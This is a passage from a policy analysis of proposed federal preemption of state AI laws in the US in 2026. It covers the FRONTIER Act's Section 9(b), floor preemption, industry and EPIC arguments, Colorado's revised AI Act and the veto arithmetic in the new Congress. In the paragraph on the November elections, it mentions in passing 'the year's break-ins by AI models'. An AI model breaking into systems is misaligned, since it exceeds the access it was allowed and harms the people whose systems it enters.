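On 23 July the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which has a narrower override. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about risk, third-party audits and incident reporting. All three areas are procedural, so "substantive" here seems to mean any real new duty.

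The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which means federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She has not released the full text.

Suppose Congress requires a yearly audit, and California later requires biological filters to stop 95 per cent of expert attempts to get weapons help.

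| Form of override | What would happen to California's filter rule |
|---|---|
| Three-year freeze on state laws about AI development | Unenforceable until the freeze ends |
| Section 9(b) of the July bill | Probably survives, because a filter level is not a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports |
| Floor preemption | Survives if it counts as more protective |

For the last row, someone has to decide which laws are more protective, a difficulty that Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises. A state might demand a strict filter but audit it only every two years. A court that compared the laws duty by duty would keep the filter rule and strike down the weaker audit rule, but a court that compared them as a whole could decide either way.

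The technology industry wants one set of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argued at a debate on 1 December that conflicting state laws are especially hard on small businesses. That complaint is reasonable for state AI laws in general, 131 of which were enacted in 2025 alone, according to CCIA figures cited by Broadband Breakfast. It is much weaker against rules that apply only to the few companies able to train the largest models.

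CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue its economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on that assumption.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied at the same debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". All seven existing common floors date from the past three years, so a similar freeze at the end of 2023 would have blocked the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC would accept a common national standard if Congress matched the strongest state protections. His proposal would give companies the consistency they ask for, but with stricter requirements than most of them want.

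The threat of a federal override can weaken a state law even without a federal statute. A federal order of December 2025 set up a team in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the Act with a law based on giving notice. EPIC says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements. The Act was not a frontier safety law, but its history fits the critics' prediction, because legislators under pressure kept the disclosure requirements and removed more demanding duties.

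The November elections count against another part of that prediction. If the Accord had satisfied the public's demand for action, interest in limits should have faded, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. It also reports support in both parties for ideas as strong as compulsory kill switches and a ban on superintelligence. The Accord may still have had a calming effect, since voters may have been thinking mainly of data centres and the year's break-ins by AI models kept the subject in the news, but any such effect was too small to end the debate.

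Democrats will control both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Trump favours self-policing and wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard that replaces state laws. He is more likely to sign a bill that requires audits and reports than one that sets a fixed safeguard level, and he may ask for broad preemption of state laws in return. If Democrats agree, states will lose much of their power to set a safeguard level themselves. If they insist on floor preemption, which lets states exceed the federal minimum, a federal process law could pass and California could still add stricter requirements.
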